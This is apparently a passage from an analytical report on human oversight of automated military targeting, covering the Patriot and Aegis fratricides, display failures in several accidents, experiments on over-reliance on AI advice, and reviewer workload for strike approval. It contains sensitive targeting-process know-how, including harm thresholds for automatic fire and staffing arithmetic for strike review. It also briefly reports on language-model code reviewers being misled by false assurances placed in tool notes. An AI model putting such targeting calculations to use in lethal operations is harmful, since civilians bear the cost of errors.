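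They also report that practitioners have found the levels hard to use. Several airlines wrote rules based on levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids on and off in many combinations. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies to another critic, David Kaber, that simpler or more elaborate versions of the model can address some of the doubts about its use in design. Despite this dispute, Johnson (2025) describes the trade-offs as "clear" and cites the 2014 meta-analysis for them.

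*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task this way than under full automation, and they made fewer tracking errors than when they did everything by hand. The authors conclude that pilots should keep control of weapon release. However, fast responses to the monitoring task do not show that a pilot would notice a wrongly identified target.

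Designers can reasonably start testing at the line between analysis and decision, but the evidence is too weak to treat that line as a fixed rule, especially for trained crews.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a US Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired one missile in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

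The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending jet met them, because they covered the many models available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The inquiry board also found that the rules of engagement, which the crew followed, were too weak to stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and then firing in self-defence.

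Two separate means of identification failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could also have queried the jet with simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them, perhaps partly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew that knew the two jets were flying together would have had good reason to doubt the label.

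The British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command's finding was narrower. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board concluded that an IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. But a missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy when friendly equipment is known to fail, and both the software and the crew treated it as strong evidence.

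### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the impact killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

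Central Command's public summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which designated the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not describe the violation.

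The two accounts may describe the same order, which the director meant as preparation but the summary presents as a command to fire. They differ on whether the operators were tracking the jet or a false echo. If the same interference affected both radars, both reports contained an error from the same source, and the second did not confirm the first.

The two shootdowns probably involved different levels of automation. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, which fits the British account of the Tornado shootdown. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the system fired by itself after someone gave an order without understanding that it permitted the system to fire. Neither human approval nor a manual safeguard on automatic fire prevented deaths.

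### Two out of eleven

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two killed three friendly airmen. Hawley gives the system's rate of fratricide, or attacks on its own side, as 18% (two of the 11 engagements).

The underlying rate is hard to estimate from so few cases. Even if the engagements had been independent and equally risky, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. In fact, the engagements differed, because the software made two different kinds of misclassification and commanders changed the procedure between the two.

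The figure also depends on what one counts. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so two losses amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. A pilot would want to know that rate, but the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft is more useful to a battery commander about to fire.

Even fairly accurate software can produce a large share of false alarms when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose it mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms. If it also detected nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that expects a heavy missile attack would have no reason to suspect that so many were false.

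### Hawley's diagnosis and the Defense Science Board's

Hawley traces the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", meaning automating functions without considering how this affects the remaining operators. Nobody had worked out which tasks Patriot left to its operators, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and equipment were together. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The problem was not fully fixed, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. The Army taught rote drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

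Part of the trouble came from reusing an older design. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will accept great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning jets. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The Army began to rely on that mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

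Hawley is writing with hindsight, but he had described the main dangers in a 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley says only that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make, not how many or when.

The Defense Science Board first says that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It then says that air-defence systems did not share enough data, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its third criticism is that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. The board recommends more operator control, but it also calls the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the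 board counts eight as certain hits and the ninth as probable.

A working IFF would have saved the Tornado. It might not have saved the F/A-18 if Hawley is right that the crews were looking at a false track, because there would have been no aircraft at the track's location to answer a query. The confusion over the operating mode matters more for that accident, so repairing the transponders alone would have fixed only one of the two problems.

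### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot, but from ships. Kahn and colleagues compare the two and find that both give operators similar choices. Operators can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. They can have the software pick out threats for a person to engage, or have it fire by itself at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it.

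Aegis divides these choices more finely, letting crews switch on separate rules that the Navy calls doctrines. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes false tracks such as weather clutter. Others cover engagement. A captain can therefore automate the queries and leave both identification and firing to sailors. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

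The services also used their systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify a track, and they could do this by hand even while the ship was in an automatic mode. Their training material included a warning that equipment such as IFF might fail.

More human control has not made Aegis safe. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information in 1988. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, after defending its carrier group against drones and missiles from Yemen, fired at two American F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators concluded that the captain's decision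 to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

The ship's IFF was faulty, which the sailors on watch did not know, and the Navy later found a related software problem across its fleet. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the data link between ships and aircraft had also been down for about three hours that evening. People on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". In its official summary, the U.S. Navy gives more weight to human causes, citing too little training together, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group.

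As with the Tornado, a friendly aircraft did not identify itself, and people assumed it was the threat they expected. A 1991 Navy training manual had told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not send a correct IFF reply. Putting a person in charge of identification helps when that person has evidence the software lacks, but the captain of the *Gettysburg* had been relying on the same faulty equipment.

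These cases cannot show which service's approach is safer. Patriot mostly faced ballistic missiles in 2003, while the *Gettysburg* faced slower drones and cruise missiles, and nobody has published comparable counts of correct and mistaken engagements. Aegis has the advantage of separate settings, which let a commander automate a fast task without automating the next one.

### How to choose

A team fielding a new system can begin with the work it will leave to people. For each of the four functions, the team should write down what the software will do, what the operator must still do, and what evidence the operator will have besides the software's output. If the operator will have no other evidence for a particular check, the team should not count that check as a safeguard.

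Gathering and sorting information are usually the best candidates for a high level of automation, because nobody can watch every feed. The settings still have to fit the location; Patriot's worldwide criteria for identifying missiles, for example, needed narrowing for Iraq. Automating the decision needs a stronger reason, such as a lack of time or a test in which the intended operators did better with recommendations than without them. The test should include both wrong recommendations and system breakdowns.

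The choice between approval and veto depends on which mistake does more harm when the operator does not answer in time. Let *p* be the chance that the target is a real threat, *H* the harm if a real threat goes unanswered, and *F* the harm of firing at the wrong target. Firing by default, as a veto system does, causes less harm on average only if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

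Suppose a missile would kill 20 people, and the object on the screen might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two. The threshold is then 2/22, or about 9%, so a veto could make sense even if most alarms were false. For the supposed barracks that is really a workshop with 60 employees, if waiting a day for a new photograph would cost at most one life, the threshold is 60/61, or about 98%, and approval is clearly the better arrangement. These calculations are crude, and the law forbids some attacks whatever the result, but people have to state their assumptions about *p* to do them.

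Each kind of threat needs its own estimate of *p*. All nine real missiles that American Patriots engaged in 2003 were ballistic. The only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft. A commander with those figures might have allowed automatic fire against ballistic missiles and demanded more evidence before firing at an apparent anti-radiation missile.

A step has to be automated when there is less time to act than a person needs to look at independent evidence. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. If approval means pressing a button within seconds of seeing a label, the system is already close to automatic, and it is better to plan for that openly. The human decision then has to come earlier, when a commander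 turns on the automatic mode and limits it to certain threats, directions and hours.

The commander should also decide in advance when to switch off automatic mode. Losing IFF or the link to headquarters is a good reason to do so, because false alarms become more likely and the crew loses the means to recognise them. Everyone who can give an order also needs to know which mode is on, or an order to make the system ready may again cause it to fire.

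Few targeting decisions are as urgent as missile defence. If a launcher is preparing to fire, the urgency may justify using software to recommend a weapon, with a person still approving the strike. For a fixed building, a planner can leave target nomination to an analyst who has looked at a recent image.

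## Designing displays that operators can understand

Leaving a step to a person works only if the display accurately shows that person what the machine is doing. In each of the four accidents below, a different feature of the display or controls misled trained people about equipment that was mostly working.

### A light that showed a command

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began when a pump failed and the reactor could no longer pass its heat to the steam system. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open when the pressure fell again. The valve discharged cooling water for more than two hours, according to Marsh (2023) in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*.

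The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators believed the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. The operators saw the level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

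The commission also blamed poor training and bad decisions. The operators had other evidence besides the light. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which pointed to a leak, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and they were used to high temperature readings there.

A display should show the measured state of a thing, and if it can show only a command, it should label the command as such. Suppose a commander cancels a strike and the screen changes to "cancelled" as soon as the software sends the message. If the aircraft's radio is down, the crew will still attack. If the screen instead showed "Cancellation sent 14:02, crew has not confirmed", the commander would know to try another radio.

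Alarms at Three Mile Island made it harder for operators to understand the plant's condition. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so lit alarms were normal. More than 100 went off in the first minutes of the accident, and nothing distinguished the urgent ones from the rest. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag hung over one of the indicator lights for the emergency feedwater valves. Designers can make alarms easier to interpret by grouping those that have one cause, ranking them by urgency and removing any that require no action.

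### Steering that moved to another console

A mode is a setting that changes what a control does. Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as though the system were in a different mode. The Patriot officer made this mistake when ordering launchers to "ready," which set off a missile.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was entering the crowded Singapore Strait at about 20 knots. Its captain saw the helmsman struggling to both steer and adjust the throttles, and ordered a sailor at a second console, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. According to Singapore's official investigation, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the steering also moved to the lee helm. The ship was in a backup manual mode in which any console could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement.

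The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and reported a steering failure. Nobody on the bridge checked whether he was right. The ship had needed some right rudder to hold its course against the current, and without it the bow began to swing left, towards the tanker *Alnic MC*.

Uneven thrust then made the turn worse. Normally the ship's two throttles were "ganged", so moving one moved both. The transfer between consoles broke that link, but the lee helmsman didn't notice and slowed only the left propeller when the captain ordered the ship to slow down. About two minutes before the collision, the left shaft was turning at 66 revolutions a minute and the right one at 90. Control of the steering then passed back and forth between the bridge and an emergency station at the stern. The tanker's bow hit the destroyer less than three minutes after the helmsman's report, killing ten sailors.

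The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigated and concluded that steering was available throughout, as summarised in its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). According to the full findings, reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing one emergency button at the ship's control console would have restored control and probably avoided the collision.

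The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's oversight, which had left the crew with inadequate training and with written procedures that did not explain how to transfer control. Several sailors were temporarily assigned from a ship with different controls, and the lee helmsman was acutely fatigued. But the NTSB also found that the touch screens' design made the errors more likely. Professional Mariner reports that the Navy decided to replace the screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, starting in the summer of 2020.

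Better training might have prevented the accident, but tired sailors will always stand some watches, so the controls have to allow for fatigue. A console that loses the steering should show in large letters which console now has it, and a transfer should need agreement at both consoles except in an emergency. The NTSB's recommendation that destroyers stay in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies also restores a safeguard against accidental transfers.

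Targeting software can be in a mode that the display doesn't show. Suppose an analyst on the night shift sets the map to show only vehicles that the detector labels with at least 80% confidence, then goes home. The analyst who takes over sees no vehicles on a street and may conclude that it is empty. A line across the top of the map reading "31 detections hidden by filter" would prevent that mistake.

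### Automation that handed over without warning

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against stalling. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had already left the cockpit. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night, without knowing their speed.

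One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft went from cruising flight into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and all 228 people on board died.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither co-pilot mentioned it. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) explains why the warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning, although the stall was by then very deep. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the way out of the stall, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, and it stopped when the pilot pulled the nose up.

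Another display may have prompted the pilot to pull up. The flight director is a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose. During the emergency, the bars disappeared and reappeared, and they sometimes indicated a climb. The pilot died in the crash, so nobody can ask him what he was looking at. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that investigators can account for most of his inputs, but not all of them.

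Bainbridge had warned about handovers like this one. In a better handover, the display would show the operator what has stopped working, what still works and what the operator must now do. It would also withdraw any advice that depends on the failed sensor. If a targeting system loses its drone video, for example, it should freeze a launcher's symbol rather than keep moving it along a predicted road as if the video were still live. It should also mark the symbol "last seen four minutes ago" and cancel any recommendation that needs the launcher's current position.

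### A climbing airliner and reports of a dive

The *Vincennes* recorded its radar data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew reported. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the airliner climbed continuously from take-off. It was at about 11,000 feet when it was 16 nautical miles from the ship, and at 12,950 feet when the first missile left the launcher.

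The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data over the ship's internal voice network, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire.

Four large screens showed the captain and his advisers a labelled map but could not display altitude, which appeared only as a number on a smaller readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, somebody had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one, during a gunfight in which the ship was turning so hard that equipment fell over. The captain did not normally use his own readout because he thought his operators read theirs better. His air-warfare adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout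 directly in front of him. He later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

By then the crew had already labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter because of a separate display problem. Early in the flight, the identification supervisor's equipment registered a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The symbol he had selected on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies stayed around the airfield until an operator moved it by hand. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions probably carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout, and the ship's main system never attached the military code to it.

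Investigators could not establish why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously makes new data fit a story they already believe. The investigators also thought he might have called out falling distances that others heard as altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers on his readout. Another sailor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the system recorded that figure 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell.

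According to *The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. But the system had by then given the airliner a new number, 4131, and assigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet, so the answer described the jet. The 1988 report concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but that finding concerned the number 4131. The report's timeline shows an operator briefly selecting a contact numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360. This supports the later account and points to another hidden change, the renumbering, that the display should have shown to operators.

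The crew relied too heavily on one electronic reading, the stray military code. But the investigating admiral thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system, and Kahn and colleagues accordingly treat the case as a bias against the automation. That is closer than calling it a simple case of trusting a machine too much, but the adviser never looked at the correct altitude, so he did not weigh it and reject it. If the crew had been told to trust the system more, they would have found the code more persuasive. Telling them to trust it less would have given the adviser another reason to ignore the altitude.

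The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warning. Even so, Crowe recommended a way to show on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending. One officer had told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. An upward arrow on the large screen would have let that officer show the captain that the aircraft was climbing.

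### Whether explanations help

In these accidents, people misread facts that instruments had measured. AI systems also present conclusions, such as "this building is a barracks", and designers often add explanations, hoping that users will catch the wrong conclusions. Experiments only partly support this hope. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) indicates that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

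In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and they were no more accurate than when they saw only the answer.

Language models' fluent explanations may make the problem worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions using a model's responses. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that a target recommendation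 should include a link to the original image rather than another paragraph of reasoning.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people across five studies solve mazes with an AI system's advice. In a hard maze, tracing a highlighted route to see whether it crossed a wall was much easier than finding a route, and people given that kind of explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes the explanation made little difference because people could already check the answer easily. The researchers interpret reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

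The form of an explanation matters as much as its content. If the software recommends a building because "activity is consistent with military use", an analyst would have to examine hours of video to test that claim. If the software instead marks the 20 seconds in which it detected uniformed people at the gate, the analyst can watch them and see that the people are factory workers in overalls. This check is quick, but it covers only the evidence that the software displays.

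Displays can widen the evidence operators see by including the case against the machine's answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), 80 online workers checked factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who used search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing workers model-written arguments both for and against the claim reduced this over-reliance, but did not produce significantly better results than search. Giving them both search results and an explanation was also no better than search alone.

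All these experiments used civilians, mostly on short tasks without danger. Their results are a better reason to test a design feature than a basis for predicting how much it will help a targeting officer.

Some developers might have a second AI model check the recommendation instead. Liu and Gao tested a similar arrangement in software security. In more than 16,000 trials, 11 model configurations looked for vulnerabilities in code, with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that the code included a safety check, and others contained a false alarm that a check was missing. False assurances lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the missing check.

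Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note in a separate step and then showing which notes it had refuted worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. If targeting models behave similarly, "no school within 500 metres" needs more checking than "possible school nearby", because a reviewer is less likely to question it.

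### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

An operator who sees the software's label first may look only for evidence that supports it. Designers can counter this by requiring the operator to record a judgement before the label appears. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing, because they make the user think about the case before accepting advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three display designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design had people answer before they saw the AI system's suggestion and then let them revise, another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs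 that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A commander should therefore expect complaints about a display that works, and should not choose one by asking users which they like.

In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with AI help. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful. Answering first did not slow them down.

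In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases, Selin Everett and colleagues found that it made little difference whether clinicians saw a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. With either order, the model also summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, which may have mattered more than who went first.

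Asking analysts to judge an object before they see the software's identification can reduce their reliance on good advice as well as bad. Suppose the software identifies 100 objects and gets 10 wrong. Suppose also that judging first lowers the share of wrong identifications that analysts accept from 60% to 40%, and the share of correct ones from 95% to 88%. Analysts would accept two fewer false identifications but reject about six more true ones. The rule is worthwhile only if accepting a false identification does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That could easily be true for a building in a town, since staff can photograph it again the next day, but not for an incoming missile.

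The rule is also useful only when the operator has evidence to judge besides the software's output. An analyst with the satellite image can write "workshop" before seeing the label, but a lawyer whose file contains only the software's summary would be guessing.

### A display for a target recommendation

The table applies these findings to the supposed barracks that is really a clothing workshop.

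| Item on the screen | Example | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of each fact | "Barracks": database entry, ten years old. Image: six days old | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Sunnie Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which did not test ages |
| Contradictory evidence | Delivery vans and a new public entrance in last week's image | Some: showing both sides reduced over-reliance in Si and colleagues' experiment, but was no better than search |
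| Shared sources | Priority score, harm estimate and summary all use the same entry | None of these experiments tested it |
| Uncertainty | "I'm not sure what this building is used for now" | Some, from the wording experiment described below |
| What nobody has checked | Nobody has counted the people entering by day | Indirect: Liu and Gao's models trusted false assurances |
| What would change the answer | Civilians arriving for work in the morning | Some, from the small clinical experiment described below |

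In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty on 404 people who answered medical questions with a language model's help. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. The experiment did not test whether a percentage would work as well as words.

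A percentage can also mislead if it covers only part of the conclusion. A vision model may be 96% confident that an image shows a two-storey building, but that figure doesn't indicate who works inside. The screen should show each percentage next to the claim it applies to, and list the building's current use as "unknown" if nobody has checked it.

Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew (2023) studied the kind of explanation in the last row, which shows what change in the input would have changed an AI system's answer. Seven therapists and ten laypeople used the system to assess the movements of stroke survivors. These explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers by 21% compared with highlighting the features that the system had used. The study had only 17 participants, so the result justifies a larger test but is not a dependable estimate. Regardless of that result, the row is useful to an analyst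 because it identifies what the next drone flight should look for.

The accident investigations support showing operators three more things, though no experiment covered here measured their effect on targeting. The screen should show the current mode and any active filters, separate orders sent from actions confirmed, and indicate whether a moving object's altitude, speed and distance are increasing or decreasing. This information belongs on the main display, because on the *Vincennes* the correct altitude was on a readout that the adviser did not consult.

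A full page of caveats on every recommendation would recreate the alarm problem at Three Mile Island. The main screen can show only the oldest fact on which the recommendation depends, the strongest contrary evidence and the most important missing check, with the rest one click away. In the barracks case, the analyst would first see last week's image without a label and record what the building appears to be. The recommendation would then appear beside the analyst's answer. If the two disagree, both should stay in the file that goes to the lawyer and the commander, so that whoever approves the strike can see that the analyst thought the building was a workshop.

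## Giving reviewers enough time

An analyst who judges a doubtful image before seeing the software's answer may need half an hour to do it properly. Planners can work out before a campaign whether their staff will have that much time. They need to know how many candidates will arrive per hour, how long a proper review takes and how many reviewers will be on duty.

### The calculation

The number of reviewers on duty (*c*) must exceed the arrivals per hour (*λ*) multiplied by the hours per review (*S*): *c* > *λS*.

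Suppose software sends 1,000 candidates a day, spread evenly around the clock, and each needs 30 minutes of review. About 41.7 arrive every hour and require about 20.8 hours of review, so at least 21 people must be reviewing at all times. With only ten reviewers on duty at all times, they have at most 14.4 minutes per candidate. If they take 30 minutes for each, they finish 480 a day and the backlog grows by 520 a day.

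These figures assume that everyone on duty reviews without pause. If breaks, handovers and phone calls take a fifth of each shift, the minimum number on duty rises from 21 to 27. Filling 27 posts day and night takes 95 people working 48 hours a week.

Planners have to repeat the calculation for every step, because the slowest step limits the whole process. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 candidates in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each.

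### Why queues form before everyone is busy

Twenty-one reviewers who can handle 1,008 candidates a day can still fall behind when 1,000 come in a day, because candidates arrive unevenly and some take two hours to review. Reviewers are idle when few candidates arrive, and they can't use that lost time during the next rush. If one bad evening leaves 50 candidates waiting, the team needs more than six days to catch up, because it has room for only eight extra candidates a day.

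| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before review | Time to clear 50 waiting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99% | Nearly 3 hours | 6 days |
| 22 | 95% | 19 minutes | 21 hours |
| 23 | 91% | 8 minutes | 12 hours |
| 25 | 83% | 2 minutes | 6 hours |

The waits come from a standard formula that A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. It assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times. The three-hour wait is a long-run average that would take weeks to build up. Waits would be longer if candidates arrived in batches, for example after each satellite pass.

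A step that depends on one specialist backs up much sooner. If that person is busy 80% of the time with half-hour reviews, a file waits two hours on average. If they are busy 95% of the time, the average wait is nine and a half hours. US Central Command reportedly had one civilian-harm specialist left when the Iran war began.

### Strikes per day and review time

The arrival rate in this calculation is the number of candidates that reach reviewers, including those they reject. Strike totals are a poor substitute for this rate. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, but staff had prepared many of them long before. Lopez (2026) reported in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening as the result of months and sometimes years of planning "against this particular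 target set". If staff had prepared 1,000 targets over 100 days, they would have had to review an average of only ten a day.

The total is therefore not evidence of either rushed or careful review. Preparing targets early also means checking shortly before the strike that nothing has changed. At five minutes per target, comparing new and old images of 1,000 sites takes about 83 hours of work. Ten people could finish in a little over eight hours if they had the new images.

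The school in Minab needed this kind of check. Reporting in September strengthened the case that haste contributed to that strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told Bloomberg it had identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, as well as the outdated record.

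Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, estimated review time from public figures for Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli Air Force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were assessing targets at any one time, which would allow just under 17 minutes per target. Elliott thought diligent review was implausible at that pace. The estimate is fragile because it rests on a guess about staffing and because, as Elliott accepts, the military had probably validated some of the targets earlier.

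In a comment on the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected that not every target file needs a lawyer and that well-trained commanders can spot many legal problems themselves. But Cox had also reviewed thousands of files and several times raised concerns that prevented a strike from killing civilians. That experience is a reason to send lawyers the files most likely to need legal review when they cannot read every file.

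### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of hurried review also comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

They described Lavender as software that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

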